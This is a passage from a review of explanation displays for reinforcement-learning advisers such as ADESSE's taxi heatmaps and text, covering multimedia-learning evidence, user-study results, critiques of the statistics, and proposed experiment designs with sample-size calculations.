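| Coherence | Leave out unnecessary material | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Redundancy | Don't print the words that a narrator is speaking | 0.10 | 0.15 in the opposite direction |

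The wider figures are probably a better guide because they include results from many laboratories. Even the results from Mayer's group look smaller when researchers pool all of them. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* found an average effect of 0.37 across 591 measurements, and the effects shrank slightly over the years. That average is close to the 0.38 that Noetel and colleagues found for 11 principles. The average effect on cognitive load was smaller, at 0.22.

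These results all come from instruction, where people study a lesson and then take a test, whereas a driver with an adviser has to decide whether to follow a recommendation that might be wrong. The reviews measured learning and cognitive load, so they can't show whether a better layout leads to better decisions.

Putting related information together helped more when learners had to connect many ideas (an effect of 0.78) than when the material was simple (0.28). Good design also mattered more when learners could not control the pace. Both findings suggest that layout could matter in the taxi task, which involves many connected quantities and a new decision every ten minutes. But these design principles tend to help beginners more, and many drivers are experts. Noetel and colleagues give the example of labels on a picture of the brain, which could help junior doctors but distract senior ones.

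Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, point out that two meta-analyses support the principle that placing text near a picture helps, but that the cause remains uncertain. The usual explanation is that a shorter distance reduces unnecessary cognitive load. If the cause is something else, such as a clearer link between the words and the picture, a line connecting the two might work just as well.

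### Applying the principles to an adviser

Spatial contiguity suggests putting the reasons for a forecast next to the cell they describe. In ADESSE, a list for cell B could open in a box beside B, as long as it doesn't cover neighbouring cells the driver needs to see. The designer could also put the colour scale close to the map and label its ends "few passengers per taxi" and "many passengers per taxi", instead of explaining the colours on a separate help page.

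To apply signalling, the program could connect the words to the map visually, for example by outlining the cells for the streets near the station when the text mentions them. ADESSE's lettered cells already do something similar.

Coherence is a reason to keep the list short. In the earlier taxi forecast example, three inputs made up 94% of the total attribution, so extending the list to the six that ADESSE suggests would have added almost nothing. Applying coherence here goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because many of the experiments removed interesting but irrelevant details, such as entertaining stories, whereas a list of weak inputs is dull. Removing such details helped more when they would otherwise have stayed on the screen throughout, with an effect of 0.43. This supports letting the driver open and close the list, as ADESSE does.

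It is harder to decide whether the text should repeat what the map shows. "Demand is high in this cell" repeats the colour, while "demand is high because the last half hour was busy" adds a reason. Dual coding theory predicts that people remember the demand better if they see it in both forms, but cognitive load theory predicts that they waste effort checking that the two match. The redundancy figures in the table don't settle this, because they concern words that people hear and read at the same time. In other experiments, people learned more from a self-explanatory diagram when researchers removed the text that repeated it.

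But not every map is easy to understand by itself. ADESSE's darkest red marks an index of zero, and many people would expect red to mean a busy area, as it does on many heatmaps. A few words saying what the colour means could prevent a driver from reading the map backwards. Once the colours are familiar, the text can mainly give reasons and conditions.

### Four possible reasons for an advantage

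If drivers made better decisions with ADESSE than with five LIME maps, the improvement could have at least four causes. ADESSE adds words, contains less material, shows different information and covers more than the current step. A designer would need to know which of these helped before deciding what to keep.

Researchers could test whether words help by giving two groups the same heatmap and the same three most important inputs, written in words for one group and shown as icons with plus and minus signs for the other. Comparing a heatmap alone with the same heatmap plus text would not isolate the effect of the words, because the text would usually add information too.

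Testing whether the amount of material matters requires a comparison without text. One group would see all five saliency maps in full, and the other would see the same maps with only the ten most influential cells coloured. If the second group did better, the likely reason would be that they had less material to look at. They would also have less information, but it would be of the same kind.

To test the content, each group would see a single map with the same number of cells and the same colour scale. The colours would show influence on the recommendation for one group and demand per taxi for the other. Neither group would see text or arrows.

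Finally, researchers could test whether seeing later steps helps by giving two groups the same heatmap and varying only the arrows. One group would see an arrow in the current cell, and the other would see arrows in every cell. Towers and colleagues' results suggest that seeing later steps may help, but their experiment did not separate this effect from that of the explanations' format.

Researchers could study all four causes together by creating two versions of each feature and combining them in every way, which gives 16 displays. With 480 participants, only 30 people would see each display, but 240 would still see each version of a given feature. This design could also show whether the effect of one feature depends on another, for example whether words help only when there are few cells to look at.

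Mayer recommends a simpler value-added experiment, which compares a basic lesson with the same lesson plus one feature. It needs fewer displays but cannot show how several features work together.

### Short and long texts during a Dota 2 match

*Wait, But Why?* (Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues, 2021) tested a map with text during a game. Earlier research had found that people who use an intelligent system often ask why it did something, but that expert commentators on video games mostly describe what is happening. The study aimed to explain this mismatch. Viewers might already understand the reasons, lack time to take them in, or want explanations that commentators can't produce quickly enough.

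The researchers recruited 131 players of Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a fixed map, and analysed the results of 111. Everyone watched the first ten minutes of a recorded professional match with its original commentary and could not pause the video. One group saw only the video. The other two also saw a map of the game next to it, with a marker appearing where each of 12 important events happened. Clicking a marker opened a window over the map with a title, a small picture and text.

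One map group got text that described what had happened in one or two sentences, averaging 22 words. The researchers based these descriptions on the commentary. The other map group got text that explained why the event had happened, averaging 75 words. Three expert players had each written an explanation of every event, and the researchers chose the one that had most in common with the other two.

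Afterwards, participants rated their mental effort and answered seven questions about which of the match's ten players had done certain things, such as landing the first attack.

| Group | Correct answers out of 7 | Mental effort (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| Video, map and short "what" texts | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| Video, map and longer "why" texts | 4.64 | 6.20 |

People with the short texts remembered significantly more than people with only the video, and people with the longer texts reported significantly more effort than the video-only group. No other differences between groups were significant, including those between the two text groups in recall and effort.

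Robertson and colleagues conclude that "why" explanations demand too much from people watching a game in real time. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The "why" texts were more than three times as long as the others, so any extra effort could have come from their length. In addition, all the questions were about what had happened, so the study didn't test whether the "why" texts improved people's understanding of the reasons.

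The gain from the short texts also has several possible explanations. The video-only group had no map, so the markers alone might have helped by drawing attention to important events. The texts also repeated information from the commentary, which gave people a second chance to notice it.

The researchers also excluded anyone in the map groups who had clicked fewer than half of the markers. The video-only group had no equivalent rule, so the map groups may have ended up with more attentive people. However, the group with the short texts had the lowest average skill at the game, which probably reduced its score.

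The experiment therefore shows that a map with brief texts can help people follow a fast game, but it doesn't show that adding text to a map helps. The participants only watched other people play. They received no advice and made no decisions, so the experiment also provides little evidence about whether a combined explanation would help a driver judge a recommendation.

### The case against adding text

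Even short texts take the driver time to read. At 238 words per minute, an average speed that Robertson and colleagues cite, one of their short texts takes about 5.5 seconds and a longer one about 19. Over a full taxi shift with one text per step, reading takes about 5 minutes for the short texts and 17 for the longer ones. Either could be acceptable for a parked driver with ten minutes between decisions, but not for someone who has to act within seconds.

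Adding a second form of explanation can also confuse people. They have to work out how the text relates to the map, and may think the two disagree when they describe different things. In ADESSE, the list explains the demand forecast for a cell, while the cell's colour also depends on the number of available taxis. A driver could read several reasons for high demand next to a cell whose colour indicates a poor opportunity. Both would be correct if many taxis were already there, but the driver would have to know that only the colour accounts for them.

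Printed words and maps also compete for visual attention. In eye-tracking studies that Noetel and colleagues describe, people tended to look at the text at the expense of the pictures and learned less as a result. A driver might read the list and barely look at the map, missing the crowded district or the awkward next move that only the map shows.

Speech could avoid this problem, and people learn more on average from pictures with spoken words than from pictures with printed ones. The effect size in the largest review was 0.38, but it fell to 0.20 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. Speech would also let drivers keep their eyes on the road. But a spoken sentence is harder to go back to than a printed one, so a driver who missed the word "unless" could mistake a conditional recommendation for an unconditional one.

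## Did the combined explanation help people playing the taxi game?

To test ADESSE, Schleibaum and colleagues asked 28 people to play the taxi driver. Each person played two rounds of 12 steps, or two simulated hours. One round used ADESSE and the other used five LIME saliency maps per step. Half the players, chosen at random, started with ADESSE and the rest with LIME, so that practice in the first round would not favour either display. In both rounds, the screen showed the taxi's cell in yellow and the recommended cell in blue, and the player could follow the advice or pick another move.

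The players also rated both kinds of explanation from 1 to 5 on seven statements. The statements covered whether the explanations were satisfying, detailed enough and complete enough, whether they helped players understand how the adviser computed its advice and decide what to do, and whether they let players know how reliable and how trustworthy the adviser was.

### Results

ADESSE received higher ratings on all seven statements, and every difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). The table shows the other two results, with standard deviations in brackets. The confidence intervals are calculated from the reported means and t values.

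| Measure | ADESSE | LIME maps | Difference (95% confidence interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to choose a move | 38.78 (15.90) | 52.82 (27.72) | −14.0 (−23.9 to −4.2) | 0.007 |
| Total reward in 12 steps | 98.18 (13.18) | 90.18 (18.13) | +8.0 (−1.0 to +17.0) | 0.0796 |

Schleibaum and colleagues give no unit for the times, but they are almost certainly seconds per move. A round takes about 11 minutes at 52.82 seconds a move, but would take more than ten hours if the figure were in minutes. Players were about 27% faster with ADESSE, which may mean that the display was easier to understand or that they examined the advice less carefully.

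The difference in reward was not statistically significant at the researchers' 0.05 threshold. If the two displays were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur in about 8% of experiments. Schleibaum and colleagues report the p-value and call the result partial support for their hypothesis. But they write in the abstract that participants were "significantly more satisfied, achieved a higher reward in the game", and readers could easily think the difference in reward was significant too.

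Eight points is also less than the reward for one drop-off. The confidence interval runs from a loss of one point to a gain of 17, so the experiment was too small to show whether ADESSE raised the reward at all. If the true difference were 8 points, an experiment with 28 people would produce a significant result only a little over 40% of the time. An 80% chance would require about 70 people.

The adviser earned 6.85 points per step on test data, which would be about 82 points in 12 steps. Players beat this average with both displays. The situations in the game may have been easier than those in the test data, or the players may have improved on the advice by sometimes overriding it. Knowing what the adviser would have earned alone in the same games would help distinguish these possibilities, but Schleibaum and colleagues do not report it.

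### Why the text may not deserve the credit

ADESSE differed from the LIME maps in medium, amount, content and scope. Schleibaum and colleagues suggest that players did better because ADESSE was more succinct and informative. This is plausible, but the arrows alone could also explain the results, since only ADESSE showed players the later steps.

The text's contribution to the score is particularly doubtful because players had to select a cell to see its list of features. The researchers don't report how often players did this, and a player could have finished the round without opening any list.

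The experiment also had no round with the advice alone, so it doesn't show that ADESSE was better than no explanation. The LIME maps may have made players slower and less successful than they would have been with only a blue square. Two of the three kinds of saliency map may have had a similar effect in Puri and colleagues' chess experiment. Players also had no rounds with only the heatmap or only the text, so we don't know whether either would have worked as well as the combination.

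Reversing the order for half of the players doesn't fully correct for practice. Players who start with ADESSE see arrows across the whole city, so they may learn where the policy tends to go and use this in the LIME round, while those who start with LIME probably learn less about the policy. This would make the difference between the displays look smaller than it is. Comparing only the first rounds would avoid the problem but leave only 14 people per display.

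### Did players follow the advice more often?

Schleibaum and colleagues recorded the percentage of steps on which players followed the advice, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives the result. The questionnaire also asked players how much they had followed the advice and how confident they were that their own choices were better, but those answers are missing too. The appendix mentions a file with logs of every player's game, and another researcher could probably use it to calculate the percentages.

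A higher percentage of recommendations followed with ADESSE could also include more over-reliance. Suppose the adviser is right on ten steps and wrong on two. With the LIME maps, a player follows eight of the ten good recommendations and rejects both bad ones. With ADESSE, the same player follows all 12. The player's score goes up if the two additional good moves gain more than the two bad ones lose, even though the player no longer notices the adviser's mistakes.

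The researchers don't report deliberately giving players wrong advice at any step. They wanted to increase trust in the adviser, and the higher ratings for reliability and trustworthiness fit that aim, but those ratings don't show that players could tell good advice from bad.

### Who played

Twenty of the 28 players were 30 or younger, and 22 had a university degree. Eighteen lived in Germany, six in Israel, three in the United States and one in Finland. Schleibaum and colleagues write that they recruited from the demographic group represented by drivers for services such as Uber. They don't report whether any of the players had ever driven for a living.

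Experience could matter a great deal. In the Yokohama trial, Kanazawa and colleagues found that the route advice helped less skilled drivers but had almost no effect on highly skilled ones. People who have just learned a game have no habits or local knowledge to weigh against the advice, so they are probably more like the less skilled drivers. Testing whether an explanation helps drivers combine local knowledge with the advice would require experienced drivers.

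Passengers were also easy to find in the game. An average score of 90 points requires at least nine drop-offs in two simulated hours. Drivers in Yokohama spent 58% of their working time searching for passengers and about 12 minutes on each search, or roughly six passengers in two hours. These drivers were more likely to switch the application on when passengers were scarce. The game therefore provides little evidence about the quiet periods when working drivers might want advice most.

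### Later studies by the same researchers

Nobody appears to have published a replication. One bibliographic database lists no paper by the first author, Sören Schleibaum, after ADESSE, although such lists can be incomplete.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), two of ADESSE's other designers later ran similar experiments on explaining how teams of agents, such as rescue robots, divide up their tasks. The experiments used the same seven rating categories, and each participant again tried two kinds of explanation.

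In the first experiment, 20 people saw either a table showing which robot does each task, with rules about task order, or a separate flowchart for each robot. On average, they answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the table and rules, compared with 3.1 with the flowcharts. But the table and rules scored significantly higher on only one of the seven ratings, completeness. Ratings can therefore fail to reflect an improvement in understanding, and Towers and colleagues' results on confidence showed that a good rating doesn't guarantee one.

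The ratings in the taxi game have two further weaknesses. Players could see their points as they played, so a lucky round may have made them like the explanation more. Also, according to the main text, players gave ratings after each round, but the appendix lists the ratings after both rounds. If players rated the two displays together, comparing them directly may have exaggerated the difference.

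Boggess and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant to combined explanations. Its 21 participants answered questions about when robots would do a task, why they had not done it and what they would do next. For the first two types of question, they saw text together with maps. The new version of the text separated conditions that must hold from those that may matter, while the older version listed only conditions it presented as certain. People gave more correct answers with the new text for all three types of question, and all seven ratings were also higher.

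Both versions came with maps where the questions called for them, so the improvement must have come from differences in the text. This suggests that the text's content can matter a lot even when a map is present. But participants predicted what robots would do and never had to decide whether to take advice, so the experiment is not a replication of the taxi study.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

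A larger version of the taxi game could vary three parts of the display independently:

| Part | Versions |
|---|---|
| Map | none; ADESSE's index heatmap; one saliency map, for current requests; all five saliency maps |
| Text | none; the three inputs that mattered most for the forecast in the recommended cell |
| Arrows | only the recommended move; the policy's move in every cell |

Combining them in every way gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 displays. One shows the advice alone, and others show only the heatmap or only the text. The text should always be visible so that players don't have to open it. Each person would play with only one display to avoid carry-over from an earlier round.

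Comparing the index heatmap with the single saliency map would test the effect of the explanation's content. Comparing one saliency map with five would mainly test the effect of its amount, and the arrows would test the effect of its scope. If the text helped, a follow-up experiment with icons could show whether the benefit came from the words or the added information.

The main outcome should be the quality of each move, not the points it happened to earn. Researchers could measure this by simulating each possible move many times and comparing the average results. They should not use the adviser's Q-values instead, because the adviser always recommends the move with the highest Q-value, so every disagreement with it would count as a mistake. They should also record how long each choice takes, and how often players follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. To test understanding,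 they could hide the display at the end and ask players to predict the adviser's next move.

### How many players would it need?

For a comparison of two groups, the usual approximation is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where *n* is the number of people in each group, *s* is the standard deviation of their scores and Δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two standard deviations reported for reward combine to about 15.8, so detecting a difference of 8 points takes 62 people per group.

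However, the 8-point difference is between two displays that differ in several ways, and each part may account for only a fraction of it. Detecting a 4-point difference takes about 247 people per group, or nearly 1,000 people to compare four kinds of map. Showing each of the 16 displays to 62 people would take 992 people, with 248 for each kind of map and 496 for each version of the text. That would be enough to detect a difference of about 3 points between text and no text.

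Testing whether text and a heatmap work especially well together is much harder. Researchers would have to compare how much the text adds with a heatmap to how much it adds without one. Each of the four groups in this comparison would have 124 people, and the uncertainty in all four would add up. Even with 992 players, the experiment could reliably detect an extra benefit from the combination only if it were about 8 points, as large as the difference between ADESSE and the LIME maps.

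Reducing the role of luck would help more than recruiting thousands of people. The figures from the original experiment imply a correlation of about −0.08 between a player's two scores, so a player's score in one round barely predicted their score in the other. Chance and the starting situation probably affected scores more than lasting differences in skill. Giving everyone the same situations and scoring each move by its average result in simulations would remove much of this variation. If that halved the standard deviation relative to the differences between displays, about 250 players would give the same precision.

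## Do combined explanations help in other sequential tasks?

Researchers have tested parts of ADESSE's design in chess, air traffic control and several video games. None of these experiments gave people a recommendation with both a heatmap and a text. Some gave people advice with text but no heatmap. In most of the others, people watched an agent play and answered questions about it. Their answers show how well they understood the agent, but not whether the explanation would have improved their own decisions.

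### Chess advice with written reasons

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, came closest to testing text from an adviser. They used Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than an average person, to advise players in endgames, which they defined as positions with at most 12 pieces on the board.

Stockfish evaluates a position by combining more than 100 weighted factors, such as the danger to a king or the number of moves available to a player. Das and Chernova's program turns this evaluation into text in three steps:

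1. It splits the evaluation of the recommended move into its factors and puts them on a common scale.
2. It sorts the factors by weight and keeps the top few.
3. It fills in a sentence for each of these factors, with different wording for reasons in favour of a move and reasons against it.

Without the common scale, a factor that always has large numbers would top every list. The program subtracts a factor's average from its value and divides by the standard deviation, both estimated from 120 random positions. If the average for one factor is 20 and the standard deviation is 5, a value of 30 becomes 2. The program also warns players when they propose a move that ranks in the bottom third of those available, and explains why.

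A second version of the text adds three facts that the evaluation leaves out: whether the move captures a piece, gives check, or leads to checkmate on this turn or soon after. The program gives these facts more weight than Stockfish's own factors. They are good reasons for a move, but they come from a separate list the researchers wrote, so they don't describe how Stockfish evaluated the move.

Sixty people played on three consecutive days. One group received no help, and a second saw the recommended move highlighted on the board. The other two groups also saw text with the highlighted move, based in one group on Stockfish's factors alone and in the other on those factors plus the three added facts. Each day, everyone played three games without help, three with their group's form of help, and three more without help. Only the games without help counted towards the results.

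The researchers measured the share of games won, counting draws and unfinished games as half a win, and the quality of each move:

$$\text{Move quality} = \frac{100\,(k-1)}{N-1}$$

Here *N* is the number of possible moves and *k* is the chosen move's rank, counting up from the worst. The second-best of 21 moves scores 100 × 19/20, or 95.

| Comparison | Games won | Move quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight vs no help | no significant difference | no significant difference |
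| Highlight and Stockfish's factors vs highlight | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Highlight and fuller text vs no help | better | better |
| Highlight and fuller text vs highlight | better | no significant difference |
| Fuller text vs Stockfish's factors | no significant difference | no significant difference |

This is direct evidence that text can add to a picture of the advice, since the last two groups saw the same highlight as the second. But only the fuller text significantly improved on the highlight, and only in games won. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could not show that the fuller text was better than the text based on Stockfish's factors, so it's not clear that mentioning checkmate made the difference.

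The results also reflect what players learned, because they had no help in the games that counted. A beginner who reads that a move leads to checkmate may remember to look for checkmate later. A taxi driver who has the adviser on every shift needs to make a good decision while the explanation is on the screen, and the experiment didn't measure that. Players also couldn't combine the text with a map of the adviser's reasons, because the highlight showed only which move to make.

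Players with the fuller text were more likely to feel they had improved than those with no help or only the highlight. This was already true on the first day, when their results were not significantly better.

### Diagrams and text for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers also make decisions in sequence, because changing one aircraft's course affects which conflicts arise next. The European research project MAHALO tested an adviser that recommends how to keep aircraft apart. According to the project's summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, controllers saw the advice in one of three ways: as a simple drawing of the solution, with a diagram of the situation, or with the same diagram and a text about the system's reasons. Comparing the diagram with and without text comes close to testing what words add to an explanatory picture, although the diagram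 was not a heatmap.

*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* describes two simulations, with 20 controllers in the winter of 2021–22 and 16 the following spring. The researchers varied the type of display and how closely the advice matched each controller's own way of resolving conflicts, recorded in an earlier session. Controllers responded more positively to advice that matched their preferred distance between aircraft. The type of display had no overall effect on their responses, but its effect depended on how well the advice matched their preferences.

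For experts, the content of the advice may therefore matter more than the explanation. An experienced taxi driver might similarly accept a move to a favourite district without reading the explanation, and want reasons only when the adviser recommends somewhere else. Averaging results over both situations could hide a benefit of explanations in the second.

Another European project, ARTIMATION, tested a heatmap with 21 participants in 2022, according to its summary on CORDIS. Participants saw advice alone, with a heatmap or with a storyboard. The heatmap and storyboard were separate explanations, so the project did not test whether adding text to a heatmap helps.

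### Saliency maps and reward bars

In the next experiments, people studied an agent without receiving advice from it. Several used reward bars, which show a Q-value split by type of reward, much like the split by objective in *TalkToAgent*. In an invented taxi example, moving north has bars of +14 for drop-offs and −3 for empty driving, for a total of 11. Moving east has bars of +10 and −1, for a total of 9. The driver can see that north is better because it should bring more drop-offs, despite more empty driving. Like text, and unlike a saliency map, reward bars label each factor and show whether it counts for or against an action. Designers usually have to train the agent to estimate each type of reward separately, so they can't simply add the bars to an existing adviser.

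Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. In a simple strategy game, the agent had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. Participants first predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither.

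To make the maps, the program changed one property of an object, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded how much each bar changed. There were six types of reward and four possible attacks, which makes 24 bars. Each bar had five saliency maps, for different properties, so a decision could have up to 120 maps.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, seeing reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but seeing saliency maps did not (p = 0.086).

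Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations for a significant improvement over the control group. But they don't report a test of whether both were better than the bars alone, so the bars may account for most of the improvement.

The descriptions suggest that the two explanations helped people notice different things. The agent wrongly expected penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies. Only eight people noticed this, and all had seen reward bars. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen saliency maps.

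Combined explanations did less well when people had to predict the agent's next attack. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. At one of these points, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. People without explanations could guess this from a simple rule, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen.

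At every decision point, showing both explanations also added more time than maps alone and bars alone added in total. If, for example, people took 60 seconds without an explanation, 80 with maps and 100 with bars, those with both would take more than 120. People with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with ten for the other three groups together. They probably needed the extra time to work out how the maps and bars related to each other, as the theory of split attention would predict.

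### Saliency maps on video

Huber and colleagues combined saliency maps with short video clips of agents playing Ms. Pacman. Half of the 133 participants saw clips that a program had chosen around important and varied decisions, and the others saw randomly chosen clips. Within each half, some people saw saliency maps laid over the clips and others did not.

For each of three agents, participants picked the objects that mattered most to it and described its strategy. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf.

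| Measure | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Choosing better clips helped more than adding maps, and none of the improvements from the maps was statistically significant. With random clips, people who saw maps did worse at picking the important objects. The researchers tested only for improvement, so they didn't assess whether this drop could be due to chance.

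The maps may have helped people describe the agents' strategies. Among those shown selected clips, the average description score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). People who saw maps were more likely to mention that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man. Those without maps knew that Pac-Man was important, but seldom recognised the area around him as the agent's main source of information.

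Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that the colours were hard to follow in a moving picture and that people didn't know how to interpret them. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it hadn't yet learned what to look at. One sentence of text could correct this. The researchers planned to add such text and to show the maps only on request, which would make the display more like ADESSE's, but this experiment didn't test either change.

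### Reward bars on still images

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. Its two experiments used a highway-driving simulation (127 people) and Ms. Pacman (159 people). The agents had different priorities. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it favored neither.

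Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. Showing important situations instead of typical ones also helped in Ms. Pacman when people had no bars, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either game when they had bars. It may still have helped when two priorities were close. For the driving agent that slightly preferred speed to changing lanes, people with bars were right 55% of the time with important situations and 44% with typical ones. Without bars, they were right 26% and 18% of the time.

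In the experiments, people with bars saw still images while the others saw videos, so the bars were not the only difference. The still images left out the moments before and after each situation, which makes the bars' success more impressive, unless people find a still image easier to study.

The question also suited the bars unusually well, because the taller bar often shows whether an agent prefers speed or changing lanes. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the choice of situations mattered so little. Bars might help less with other questions, such as whether the agent has noticed a car in the next lane.

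### Showing what the other action would have led to

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined reward bars with a video of two possible futures. At a chosen moment, their program makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for several steps. The video shows the resulting path next to the one the agent actually took. To find moments worth showing, the program computes

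$$\text{Importance} = \left|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

where *V* is the future reward the agent expects from a state, *p* marks the actual path and *q* the alternative. In the study, *k* was 7, so the program compared where the two paths had led after seven steps, much as Amitai and Amir had done to compare two agents.

Participants judged the priorities of driving agents, as in the experiments by Septon and colleagues. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw all three types that explained individual decisions.

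| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 31% | not included |
| Video of two outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Video of two outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone in both studies. People in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice could have helped, but the first study doesn't have this problem.

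This is the clearest case of two explanations working better together than separately, but the combination seems to have included information that neither explanation gave alone. The researchers describe the bars shown alone as covering only the agent's chosen action, and the bars shown with the video as also covering the alternative. People who saw the combination could therefore compare the two actions reward by reward, which might have helped even without the video. A fair test would include a group that saw both sets of bars and no video.

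People did not necessarily like the display that helped them most. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the video alone first. One participant found the combination too confusing, but another wrote that the two explanations made sense only together. Amitai and colleagues suggest letting users open one part at a time. This would probably reduce the mental load, but users who preferred the video might never open the bars and so miss the comparison that improved their answers.

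### Text compared with a heatmap

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compares text with a heatmap directly. The agent moves through a grid towards a green square and must avoid certain coloured shapes. When a user asks why it didn't take another route, a program compares the two routes and writes a sentence about the difference. It might write that the lower route passes close to dangerous blue objects and that going up is safer.

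To write this, the program needs to know how strongly each source of reward affects each part of the grid. The researchers therefore train an extra network for each source, alongside the agent. For a source *c*, the network learns

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^{c}_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

This resembles a Q-value for a single type of reward, but without the minus sign, so a strong penalty counts as a strong influence and values are high near danger. The program averages the influence along each route and fills in a template. If the average influence of danger is 0.4 on the lower route and 0.1 on the upper one, the sentence describes the upper route as safer.

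In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether the agent would go up or down. The researchers arranged for everyone's first prediction to be wrong. Participants then saw an explanation, if their group had one, and made two more predictions. Those who saw a text explanation were right both times in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for those who saw the average Q-value of each route, 63% for those who saw a heatmap, and 55% for those who saw no explanation.

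Only the difference between text and no explanation was statistically significant. If the true figures for text and the heatmap were 86% and 63%, an experiment would need about 55 people per group for an 80% chance of a significant result. The groups here had about 20 people each.

The heatmap was coloured by the future reward the agent expected from each cell, so it was more like ADESSE's index heatmap than a saliency map. People could see which areas the agent preferred but had to work out why. The text named the dangerous object, which was what they needed for the next prediction. The sentence appeared with a picture of the grid on which stars marked the alternative route, so the text group had words linked to a map. The experiment can't show whether either would have worked without the other, and it didn't test the heatmap with the sentence.

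People rated the text easier to understand than the heatmap (4.4 versus 3.0 out of 5), and more of them found it useful (81% versus 32%). But the text comes from networks that are separate from the agent. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined these networks' values to predict the agent's actions, the predictions were correct 72% of the time, or 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. The text could therefore give a clear reason that did not drive the agent's choice.

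### Messages during a fast game

Speech could leave a user's eyes free for the saliency map. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) compared spoken and written messages in Overcooked-AI, a game where a person and an agent make soup together in a crowded kitchen. The agent was a partner and gave no advice, and the study used no saliency map.

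One part of the agent chooses a task, such as fetching an onion, and another carries it out. The program turns the chosen task into a short message, such as "I'm going to" followed by the task. The agent can choose a new task ten times a second, so the program sends a message only at useful moments, for instance when the player is in the way, and waits at least six seconds before the next one.

The 38 participants each played four 80-second rounds. Their average scores were 125 without messages, 113 with text and 116 with speech. Scores did not differ significantly between having messages and not having them (p = 0.136), or between text and speech.

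Over the four rounds, scores rose by 8.0 points per round with text messages and 11.2 with speech, compared with 4.6 without messages, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087 for text and speech combined). If the averages cover all four rounds, straight lines with these slopes start at about 118 points without messages and 99 with speech, and both end at about 132 or 133. Players who heard the agent seem to have started worse and caught up with those who got no messages, but not overtaken them.

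The text and spoken messages failed in different ways. Several people didn't notice the text at the bottom of the screen until later rounds. People noticed the speech, but felt less of a bond with the agent (3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no messages). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speaking made the agent seem like a partner who would keep to a plan, when it often changed its plan. One player who read the text noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another.

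A spoken taxi recommendation such as "head north, then east" could cause the same disappointment, so the message should make clear that only the first move is current advice.

The results might be different for beginners, since the players rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. In an earlier experiment that Fernandes and Sardinha describe, Minecraft beginners did better when an agent explained what it was doing, while experts did worse.

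### Why do the results differ?

The experiments tested different combinations, and few of them involved advice.

| Study | Advice to act on? | Picture | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and Chernova | yes | highlighted move | reasons for the move |
| MAHALO | yes | diagram of the traffic situation | reasons for the advice |
| Anderson and colleagues | no | saliency maps and reward bars | labels |
| Huber and colleagues | no | saliency maps on video | none |
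| Septon and colleagues | no | still images and reward bars | labels |
| Amitai and colleagues | no | video of two outcomes and reward bars | labels |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | no | route marked on a map | reasons for the route |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | no | none | the agent's current task |

Explanations that named an expected reward, a danger or a consequence generally helped more than saliency maps, which use colour to show where an agent's attention lay. In the goal-identification experiment by Towers and colleagues, for example, people with saliency maps did no better than guessing. But many of the questions in these experiments were about an agent's goal, which a saliency map doesn't show. Maps did better when people were asked what the agent had looked at.

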